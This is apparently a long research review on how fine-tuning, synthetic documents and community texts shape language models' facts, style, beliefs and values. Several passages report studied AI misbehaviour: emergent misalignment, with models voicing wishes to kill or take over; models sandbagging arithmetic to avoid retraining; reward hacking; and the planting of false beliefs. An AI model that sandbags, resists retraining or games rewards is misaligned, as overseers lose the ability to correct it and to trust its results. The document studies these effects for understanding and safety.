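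These are examples of emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of examples. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. On unrelated questions, the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. The model therefore seemed to be learning both how to write bad code and what kind of assistant would secretly give it to people.

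OpenAI found the same effect after training on wrong answers in many fields, but not after training on correct ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares models' hidden states before and after training on bad advice. Several of the patterns that became more active were associated with malicious characters, and experiments linked those patterns to the bad behaviour.

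This may explain why training a model to comply with harmful requests could have wider effects. The users in that training do ask for the harmful answers, but a model that keeps helping with obviously harmful plans may learn to behave like someone who approves of them. One commenter on the study reported from similar experiments that misalignment was much more common when the training answers sounded enthusiastic or obedient than when they were neutral. This fits the explanation, but it was one person's work over a week.

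Further training can make the problem worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time in OpenAI's test. After more fine-tuning, some of it on harmless data written by people, the rate was up to three times as high (about 21%). OpenAI doesn't know whether this happens in other models. But a congregation that downloaded an altered model and trained it on its own sermons would be doing something similar, so it should test the model again after that training.

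### Whether stopping early would prevent it

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion weights. Each model completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the results from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

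Any fine-tuning can change such scores a little, so the researchers measured misalignment as the difference

$$\Delta = \text{average score after secure code} - \text{average score after insecure code}$$

If the averages are 8 and 5, Δ is 3. The largest DeepSeek model had a Δ of 3.1 in one training run and 4.4 in another. Only this model and a Qwen model with 235 billion weights showed a clear effect in both runs. Three others showed it in one run, and the remaining seven showed it in neither.

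The researchers also saved copies of each model during training. For the seven runs that led to misalignment, they identified the last copy whose scores didn't differ significantly from those of the secure-code version. On average, that copy had learnt 93% of the task, and in five of the seven runs it had learnt at least 90%, so stopping training early could usually have avoided the misalignment with little loss in task learning.

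"Late" here means late in learning the task, which isn't always late in training. The large DeepSeek model was still safe after 8 of 40 steps in both runs, but not at the next copy the researchers examined. Someone who checked only the finished model would have missed the safe copy. The method can miss differences too small to be statistically significant, and under hostile prompting the early copy of the large Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one.

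This seems to conflict with the helpful-only study. Training on insecure code caused no consistent misalignment in models below 200 billion weights, yet Jinx and the newly trained Qwen models, with 30 to 35 billion, were all misaligned to some degree. The choice of questions might explain part of the difference. Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had chosen because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. However, the helpful-only study also found misalignment in other tests.

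The training data is a better explanation. In a second experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, including the small ones. The misalignment appeared when the models had learnt only 39% of the task on average, and the researchers could not avoid it in any model while keeping 90% of what the model had learnt. They also cite earlier results for Qwen3-32B, the model from which Jinx was made, which showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% misalignment after training on bad medical advice.

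Examples of compliance with harmful requests resemble reckless medical advice more than insecure code, because the harm is obvious from the answers. The two studies are therefore compatible. Both found that misalignment grew during training, and neither found it after training on comparable harmless data. Stopping training early probably wouldn't help much with a model that somebody is training to stop refusing, but this is a guess, because Schreiber and Goldstein didn't try it on such a model.

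Part of the medical result is almost true by definition, since a model trained to endanger patients will score badly on questions about human safety. When the researchers tested general truthfulness, only 7 of the 12 models got worse, and in most of the cases they examined, stopping early would have prevented the decline. For groups with their own archives, the content of the texts probably matters more than exactly when training stops, because a collection of dangerous home remedies might cause emergent misalignment but parish records shouldn't.

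### Training a character from a written constitution

Khursheed and colleagues fixed many of the faults in their own helpful-only models by teaching them how a helpful-only model should behave. They described this behavior in a document called a constitution and trained the models on conversations about it and on examples of compliance. In a second version, they also used invented documents based on the constitution.

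The resulting models still complied with harmful requests, but they showed much less misalignment and expressed less regret. They were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to be careful, and the Qwen models gave fewer censored answers about China. A likely reason is that the constitution gives the model another explanation for its training. On their own, the training examples might suggest a character who doesn't mind harming people, but the constitution describes an assistant that follows instructions and leaves moral decisions to others.

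This explanation doesn't account for every improvement. The constitution specifically covered obeying careful system prompts and answering neutrally about China, so the researchers were partly testing the models on behaviour they had trained them to show. Khursheed and colleagues say that such qualities don't come "for free" and that somebody has to specify them.

The Haiku model trained only on conversations often cited its constitution while reasoning. The one also trained on the invented documents hardly ever mentioned the constitution but behaved in line with it. However, when the researchers asked whether it was a helpful-only model or an ordinary one, it often said it was ordinary.

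The models still often agreed with delusions, despite training meant to prevent this, and they showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first. Training on the invented documents also introduced a new problem: in an arithmetic test, the models more often gave wrong answers on purpose when they had read that a high score would interfere with their assigned goal. They sometimes did this without an assigned goal, after inventing one such as avoiding retraining. Among the existing models, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 also gave wrong answers on purpose more often than the ordinary version.

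The researchers checked whether the training had only hidden the misalignment. To try to bring it out, they sent the models harmful requests before asking about power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched less formally for triggers and found none that worked reliably. These tests can't rule out hidden misalignment, but it would have to be fairly hard to find.

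Few communities could repeat this training, which also needs many generated examples. The result is still useful to them because it shows that the faults of existing altered models come partly from how they were made. A group that wants fewer refusals would do better with a model that has also been trained in how to behave than with one that has only had its refusals removed.

### The dispute over removing refusals

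Weidmann, the developer who objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, told NPR that AI models, much like search engines, are tools for finding and processing information, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. Weidmann also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". Even some people who worry about altered models see legitimate uses for them. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

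Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, was more worried about the encouragement altered models give than about the information. Some give cheerful replies to a plan to build a bomb, and Hunter feared the effect on someone with no other social contact. WYSU also reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. The evidence of such use is anecdotal, and nobody knows how often altered models have contributed to violence.

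The helpful-only study supports part of Hunter's concern. Models that confirm delusions differ from search engines in a way that matters to a lonely or disturbed person, and a system prompt asking for caution may not help. The study also weakens the case for altered models as an answer to Weidmann's objection. The altered Qwen3.5 answered every question about China that its developer had trained it to avoid, but it nearly always gave the answer the Chinese government would want.

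## Experiments on what a corpus teaches: facts, style, beliefs and values

Removing a model's refusals teaches it nothing about the group that runs it, but the group may want to use its own texts to teach the model four different kinds of things. A congregation, for example, might want its model to know when the meeting house burned down (a fact), write as plainly as the newsletter does (style), treat the congregation's teachings as true (a belief), and give a stranger the advice a member would give (conduct).

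No single method works best for teaching facts, style, beliefs and values. Retrieval is the easiest way to supply facts, though training can match it if the group first multiplies its texts many times over. Example answers teach style quickly. Documents that agree with each other can change what a model asserts and defends as true. Conduct is the hardest to change, and example answers that show the desired conduct work much more reliably than documents that describe it.

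### How big an archive is

Suppose a group has 30,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, or roughly ten printed pages. Together they come to

$$30{,}000 \times 5{,}000 = 150{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

If the model's developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, the archive is

$$\frac{150{,}000{,}000}{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.00001 = 0.001\%$$

of that amount. This sounds negligible, but the group trains on its archive last, so the share says little about the effect.

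A better measure is how much text the model reads about each fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught a model invented facts by training it on documents of about 500 tokens each. The model typically began to treat a fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At that rate, 150 million tokens would be enough for 30 to 150 facts. Many of the invented facts contradicted something the model had already learnt, so facts that don't would probably need less text. But a real archive contains many thousands of facts and mentions most of them only once or twice.

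### Facts: training or retrieval

Continued pretraining on the archive as it stands is therefore likely to work poorly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continued pretraining was ineffective for a small corpus, and proposes that a model first use the original to write a larger and more varied corpus. Researchers call these model-written texts synthetic documents.

The variety matters because next-token prediction trains a model to predict later words from earlier ones. Suppose an archive's only sentence on a certain mill is "Ruth Adler built the mill on Tanner Street in 1871." From this sentence, the model learns to predict the year from the name and the mill, but not the name from the mill, which it needs to do when a user asks who built the mill. A version that begins with the mill provides this training, and so does a question about who built the mill, followed by the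 answer. Training on the original sentence a hundred times mostly teaches the model to recite it.

Slocum and colleagues isolated the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions were used to produce them. Varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of a single text for questions about a fact's consequences, but only about as well for direct questions about the fact.

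*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent comparison of training with retrieval. Its main test has 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 long texts, mostly fiction. A large Llama model rewrote the texts or generated questions and answers about them. A Llama model with 8 billion weights then trained on up to 700 million tokens of this synthetic text, about 400 times the length of the originals. Accuracy levelled off at about 62% when the smaller model trained on only rewritten documents or only questions and answers. Retrieval without any training reached about 65%. Training on an equal mixture of documents and questions reached 67%, and about 68% when each rewritten document focused on a particular question.

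The mixture works better because the model learns partly different things from the two kinds of text. Training on questions and answers about unrelated medical records also improved its answers about the stories, so it must learn something general from them about recalling what it has read. Training gave poor results when the answers didn't include a short explanation.

Across two models and three sets of texts, the mixed training beat retrieval in five of six cases, by an average of 2.6% in relative terms. Using both together beat retrieval alone by 9.1%, so a group that can afford the training still has reason to use retrieval.

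Few groups can afford to generate and train on enough rewritten text for a whole archive. Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times as much text as the original, and one with 1.7 billion weights needs 813 times as much. For the archive of 150 million tokens, that would mean 15 billion or 122 billion tokens. The estimates come from a source of under 2 million tokens and may not hold for a larger one, but they are a reason to train on a few central texts and leave the rest to retrieval. Nobody can proofread a hundred versions of every page, so the new model will also learn any mistakes the rewriting model makes.

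### What new facts do to old knowledge

Learning new facts can make a model forget old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it couldn't. They tested it on other questions that it could answer before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning how to answer, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. A model trained only on familiar facts stayed at 96%, so the new facts caused the loss.

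Most of the forgetting came from names that resemble each other. When the researchers taught the model a million facts about things with random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing. When the invented names looked real, forgetting rose sharply with the number of facts. After learning that a made-up town called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A local archive is full of people and places whose names resemble those of others, so training on one risks the same forgetting.

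The most successful remedy was self-distillation. The trainer freezes a copy of the model early on, when it has learnt the form of the answers but few new facts, and then adds a penalty to the training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\, D(\text{frozen copy}, \text{trained model})$$

*D* measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are, and λ again sets the size of the penalty. Self-distillation reduced the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to about 2, and the model learnt nearly as many new facts. LoRA protected old knowledge less well. At every rank that Kaplan and colleagues tried, accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

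Training on synthetic documents can also damage a model by making it more likely to treat unrelated fictional and made-up things as real, which Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call reality drift. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, they found this in models trained on documents about AI systems with peculiar habits, such as promoting themselves. They compared training the finished chat model with training the base model and adding the resulting change to the chat model. The table shows their results for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights.

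| Measure | Before | Chat model trained | Base model trained, change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Gap between real and made-up names, in points | 87 | 31 | 70 |
| Decisiveness | 65 | 33 | 45 |

Decisiveness measures how consistently a model prefers one thing to another. If it chooses an item over its rival with probability *P*, the score for that pair is |2*P* − 1|, so a 50% preference scores 0 and an 80% preference scores 60 out of 100. The model lost half of its decisiveness, although most of the choices had nothing to do with the documents. A family history society would have reason to worry about the made-up names, because a model with this damage might accept an ancestor who never existed and invent a biography for them.

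However, training the base model, as earlier work on new languages did, sometimes teaches less than training the chat model. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the intended habit scored 75 out of 100 after training the chat model and 43 after training the base model. Putting the same tag before every document also reduced the drift, but it weakened the habit too.

Retrieval causes none of this damage because it doesn't change the model's weights. It also makes answers easier to check. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that when an ordinary chat model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. They counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to believe the fact, but someone consulting an archive would want to know the source.

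### Manner of speech

A model learns the form of an answer sooner than its content. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the model learned how to answer after only one or two passes through the training set, before it had learned many of the new facts.

The two kinds of learning also depend on different weights. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which seems to hold much of the factual knowledge. When the researchers trained only the attention parts, the model answered 95% of the familiar training questions correctly but learnt just 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on other old facts stayed at 93%. On a general set of instructions, training only the attention parts gave most of the improvement in answer quality that full training gave. A group could therefore train the attention parts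 on its own way of answering and use retrieval for the facts. But the experiment covered short answers and general instructions, and a dialect or a preacher's voice might be harder to learn.

Examples of how someone speaks can also teach a model the speaker's beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory in psychotherapy that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to everything else. The researchers chose three pairs of opposite beliefs about oneself: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, that almost never named the belief. The researchers then trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on one belief at a time.

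The test described new situations and offered six replies, one for each belief. Its questions covered topics the training had left out, such as rules for living, what the person notices and why an event happened. Before training, the models chose each belief one time in six on average. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

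During training, a system prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. 44% to 88% of the shift remained without a system prompt, or with one that described the model as a helpful assistant. The shift also affected tasks unrelated to feelings. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained to believe they were capable. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

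Presenting the sentences as something other than the model's own replies reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the shift was 22 points when the sentences were presented as the model's own replies, 17 as another person's thoughts and 11 as examples on a worksheet. If a group turns old letters from a hopeless time into first-person training answers, the model may learn to give up as well as learning the vocabulary. The effect would probably be weaker in a real collection, because mixing in replies based on another belief weakened it in the experiment.

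### Beliefs about the world

A model can repeat a statement without using it elsewhere, so researchers can't tell from direct questions alone whether it "believes" the statement. They use the word for a pattern of behaviour, without implying anything about experience. Slocum and colleagues invented 24 false facts of varying plausibility. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, which the model couldn't rule out because its training data ended too early. Another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

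For each fact, they had a model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where that fact was true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model on the mixture with LoRA. For comparison, they put each fact in a persuasive system prompt or used an editing method that changes single associations in the weights.

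For example, to test whether the model had absorbed the false fact that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. If it had, it should use the higher temperature in all three tasks. To challenge the belief, they then told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should rely on common sense, asked it to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

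Facts in the system prompt affected the model's work, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Direct editing mostly failed from the start. The model kept facts from documents through most of the challenges and sometimes tried to convince its opponent. Longer reasoning made no clear difference in a Qwen model.

The least plausible facts were much more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. Ordinary truth probes applied to hidden states classified most of the implanted facts as true. Probes designed to find implanted falsehoods still detected most of them, but not the most plausible ones. Training on documents can thus fill a gap in a model's knowledge more completely than it can overturn something the model has read thousands of times.

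The researchers also tested what makes documents effective. They began with poor ones, which contradicted the invented world in places, mentioned the fact only vaguely and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent or stating the fact clearly strengthened the belief considerably, while making them look more realistic mattered much less. Whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing made no difference.

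This is probably because contradictory documents train opposite predictions, which partly cancel out, while a stray placeholder has no bearing on how a sentence about oven temperatures should end. Real archives are rarely consistent, because they contain rumours, corrections and old quarrels. If apparent authority matters as little as it did in this experiment, a rumour repeated in twenty letters could influence the model more than the one official record that disproves it.

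Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the benefits of training without retraining for each fact. They trained a Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a marked place in the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe whatever appeared there. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The model remained better at telling real things from invented ones than models trained on a single fact, but it backed down more easily when a user objected.

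### Values and how strongly they spread

Much of what a group cares about is a matter of values rather than fact. A model's values show in the side it takes, for example when someone asks whether a country should stop immigration. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed such stances through training and found that fine-tuning on example answers set them early. Training a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. A different set of examples instead raised the share of answers in favour of immigration by 15 points.

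Ordinary preference training afterwards changed little, because the better and worse answers in common preference sets express almost the same values. The stances changed when the researchers built pairs whose answers clearly differed in values. A group that wants to use preference training for its values therefore needs pairs whose answers differ in those values, not just in writing quality.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a questionnaire alone could change a model's values. They wrote 594 statements about ten values, including achievement, security and conformity, and turned them into 16,000 questions asking for a rating from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they trained the model to rate its statements 1 and keep its usual ratings for the rest. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, ratings of new statements about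 the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. Ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

They then gave the models stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One person had refused to lend a large sum to a friend in need. A model that cares less about security should be readier to blame this person. The researchers measured the change as

$$\text{gain} = \Delta p_{\text{expected}} - \Delta p_{\text{opposite}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

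where each Δ*p* is the change in the probability of one of the three possible verdicts. Suppose the probability of blaming the person rises from 30% to 40%, that of a neutral verdict stays at 10% and that of excusing the person falls from 60% to 50%. The gain is then 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 points, although only 10 points of probability have moved.

The average gains were 5, 11 and 19 points, so training moved perhaps 3 to 9 points of probability towards the expected verdict. This is a small effect for models whose ratings had changed by nearly half the scale. Attempts to strengthen values had even less effect, partly because most ratings were already high.

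Conformity didn't transfer. The ratings fell as intended, but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three models. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording, because three quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while most other values were described as things people do. When they rewrote the conformity statements as actions, the gains became positive, at 2 to 4 points. Rewriting three other values as restraint and duty reduced their gains in every model. A religious group whose texts consist mainly of commandments and prohibitions may therefore get better results by training on accounts of what its members do.

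In a text-based game, training models to value achievement less lowered their scores, as expected, but training them to value power less had no consistent effect.

Communities also disagree among themselves, and training can hide this. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the training answers came from American opinion surveys. For each question, the researchers took the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and mixed them in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. They measured which side the trained model took as

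$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group. Suppose 70% of the examples come from group 1, and the model then sides with that group on 85 questions and with the other on 15. Its agreement is 0.85, so training has amplified the majority by 0.15.

Liu and colleagues found such amplification on questions the training had covered, with all three base models and all five sequences of training methods they tried. On other questions the models shifted in the same direction, but less. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the amplification. If 70% of a congregation's newsletters take one side of a dispute, a model trained on them could take that side nearly every time.

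Whether a group can correct this depends on the training method. Further fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of example answers brought the models back to the middle, however one-sided they had been. DPO on a balanced set barely moved them, and cancelling a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing opinions. For some training sequences that included training by rewards, no mixture of opinions restored the balance.

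A model can also pick up values from training text that seems unrelated to them. The researchers had one-sided models answer 5,000 ordinary questions and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the same preferences, even when the questions were school mathematics. A group that has another model write its synthetic documents or example answers may therefore import some of that model's opinions, and may not find them by reading the texts for bias.

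### When conduct doesn't follow

The experiment closest in size to the archive of 150 million tokens produced one of the clearest failures. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about a charter, a set of fair-trading rules for a fictional shipping business. They then taught it to answer users, and used 8,192 examples to teach it to choose ships for trading runs. In every example, the ship the charter required was also the most profitable. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

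The researchers repeated this, but in 164 of the examples (2%) they marked the profitable ship as the right answer instead of the one the charter required. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the rules, and a preference for following them over making a profit, about as often as the other model's did, so questions about its principles alone would not have revealed the problem.

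Rules that appeared only in the documents also transferred poorly. In another test, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed those five perfectly, but a comparison model not trained on the charter learnt them just as well from the examples. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced stories of models following these clauses with general descriptions.

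*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap after training a Llama chat model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens. The documents presented reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. The trained model spoke well of the practice and defended this view in debate. The researchers hoped it could then learn to exploit loopholes without the wider misbehaviour that often comes with such training.

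After training on coding problems with faulty tests, the models that had read the documents were more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't. Stating in the prompt during that training that loopholes were acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

In another test, documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views did shape later behaviour as planned. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. If this holds more generally, a group could teach a model customs it has never encountered, but would find it harder to get the model to treat a practice as ordinary if most of the internet condemns it.

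The order of training matters too. A group might train a model on its archive and then add a few hundred practical examples to make it more useful. If some of those examples conflict with what the archive teaches, they may determine how the model acts, even though it still describes its values the same way. The safest check is to test the model in new situations where following the group's values has a downside.

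### What invented facts leave open

Researchers use invented facts, such as those about Bergadena, because a model that knows them must have learnt them in the experiment. Parts of a real archive may already be in the pretraining data, or may resemble something that is, so it is harder to tell what the later training added.

But this control makes the material unlike a community's own texts. Slocum and colleagues usually taught one fact at a time, through documents that a model had written and revised to agree with each other. They point out that larger systems of connected beliefs, and beliefs about what is right, may behave differently, and both are part of a religious tradition. Synthetic documents also have no scanning errors or old spellings, and the material in these experiments was mostly in English, so a speaker of a small language can't use the results to work out how many versions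 of a text a model would need.

The tests of values are narrow as well. Nie and colleagues had the models choose among fixed verdicts and used GPT-4o to label which value each story involved. Two people checked a sample of the labels and found most of them reasonable. Liu and colleagues reduced each group to its most common answer. Neither study measured the open-ended advice that people ask chatbots for, and Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or what happens when a user presents contrary evidence.

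The figures for conduct also depend on the training used. Baines and colleagues used a short version of the usual assistant training, and AI companies may have better unpublished methods. The charter also came before the assistant training, whereas a group that starts from a finished chat model adds its texts afterward. Such a group can't assume that 2% of conflicting examples would have the same effect on its own model.

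## Experiments with the writings of real communities

A group that trains a model on its own words usually hopes the model will answer as the group would. To test this, researchers need texts from a real community and a separate record of how its members respond, because experiments with invented facts provide no real people's answers to compare with the model's. Researchers have mostly found both the texts and the responses on social media.

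### Partisan tweets and a voter survey

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *CommunityLM*. They trained two copies of GPT-2, a base model with 124 million weights, one on about 4.8 million tweets by Democrats and the other on the same number by Republicans. They used the copies to predict which party thought better of each of 30 people and groups, from Joe Biden to labour unions. Each copy completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a program rated the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The predicted party was the one whose copy had the higher average rating. The team checked these predictions against a national survey of 3,080 adults, taken just after the last tweets.

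The predictions were right 97% of the time, averaged over five runs. That is less impressive given that always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. Searching the tweets for each surname and rating the results scored 93%, or 28 of the 30. The 97% also came from the best of four prompt phrasings; using the name alone as the prompt scored 85%.

A model that predicts this well might still be repeating its training text. With the best phrasing, 65% of the Republican copy's completions and 70% of the Democratic copy's also appeared in the training tweets. Such repetition is close to what the surname search does, and it doesn't show how either copy would respond to something new.

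### Reacting to an event the model cannot recall

Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tried to rule out recall. They used posts by Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, nearly 50,000 from each side in the first months of the 2022 invasion, and posts by conservative and liberal Americans on X before the 2024 election. The test events were the massacre of civilians in Bucha, the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol, and the debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The team fine-tuned models on posts from before each event. For comparison, they gave other copies only a system prompt such as "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective."

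The models' pretraining data probably covered these events, so the researchers suppressed what the models had learned about them. They computed a direction for each event in the same way as a refusal direction, using prompts about that event and about similar ones. Then they found the attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) whose output matched this direction, and reduced their contribution nearly to zero. Accuracy on fill-in questions about Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, and one model, when asked what had happened there in 2022, described a town in Austria.

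The researchers then gave the models anonymous reports, for example that Western media were alleging crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town. A classifier sorted the responses into categories that annotators had drawn from the community's real posts. Of the Russian posts about Bucha, 66.5% called the event staged or faked, 28.6% rejected it by citing officials or the lack of formal proof, and 5% did neither.

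To compare a model's mixture of responses with the community's, the team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of shares and *m* is their average, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Suppose 60% of a community's posts reject a report, 30% wait for evidence and 10% accept it, while a model's answers split 30%, 30% and 40%. The averages of the two sets of shares are 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. Comparing the community with these averages gives 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.45) + 0 + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.249 − 0.132 = 0.117. Comparing the model with them gives 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.45) + 0 + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) = −0.175 + 0.271 = 0.096. The mean of the two results is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 0.11 bits. It ranges from 0 for identical mixtures to 1 for mixtures with nothing in common.

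The table shows the divergence from the community's real posts after the researchers suppressed knowledge of the event. "Opposing side" means a model adapted to the other community.

| Community and event | Fine-tuned | System prompt | Opposing side | Not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Bucha | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Ukrainian, Bucha | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Russian, Mariupol | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
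| Ukrainian, Mariupol | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Conservative, debate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Liberal, debate | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Adapted models that kept their knowledge of the events scored 0.05 to 0.09, so removing the facts worsened the scores only slightly. Gerard and colleagues call this stance transfer, meaning that the model reproduces a community's way of handling doubtful news even when it can't recall the particular news.

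A single sentence of instruction came about as close as fine-tuning on thousands of posts. Fine-tuning was closer in five of the six cases, but only by 0.01 to 0.04, and the scores varied by about as much between runs. The model given only the sentence wasn't trained on the posts, so it must have learnt how such bloggers talk from pretraining. Suppressing information about one massacre doesn't remove years of commentary on how Russian bloggers answer accusations. These communities are famous, but a parish of 200 people may barely appear in the pretraining data, and a system prompt naming it could evoke only what the model associates with parishes in general.

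The scores also overstate how closely the models match the communities. The fine-tuned models average 0.11, the same as the difference in the worked example, where the model accepted the report four times as often as the community did. Because there are only two main categories, even a crude stereotype scores fairly well. A model that called the Bucha massacre staged every time would score 0.19 against the Russian posts, not much worse than the system prompt's 0.15.

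### Voice and stance

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the test is whether a text sounds like the community's own writing. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on up to 10,000 tweets from each of six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, ranging from one that promotes eating disorders to one that campaigns against them. The comparison model had no extra training, but its prompt included 250 of the community's tweets, each cut to 20 tokens. An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and judged the fine-tuned model's tweet more typical of the community in 248.

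The annotator relied on cues such as in-group slang, recurring themes and capital letters. Tweets could match a community on all of these and still misrepresent what its members think. A classifier trained on real tweets also assigned the fine-tuned model's tweets to the right community more reliably than the prompted model's, with scores of 0.53 and 0.40, but it scored 0.74 on real tweets. In one community that discussed weight-loss drugs, the prompted model's tweets were closer in meaning to the originals than the fine-tuned model's.

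Together, the two studies suggest that a prompt is often enough to get a model to express a well-known group's broad position, while training on the group's texts adds more to the voice. This fits the evidence that models learn the form of an answer quickly.

### Recognising what a community values

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which contributions a community's members admire, which is different from knowing the community's position and voice. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including historians, gamers, socialists and people seeking legal advice. Half of the comments had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% of their community, and the other half came from the bottom 70%. A model had to tell which half each comment belonged to.

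The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the best result for each approach.

| Approach | Comment only | With the comment it answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.70 |
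| Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |
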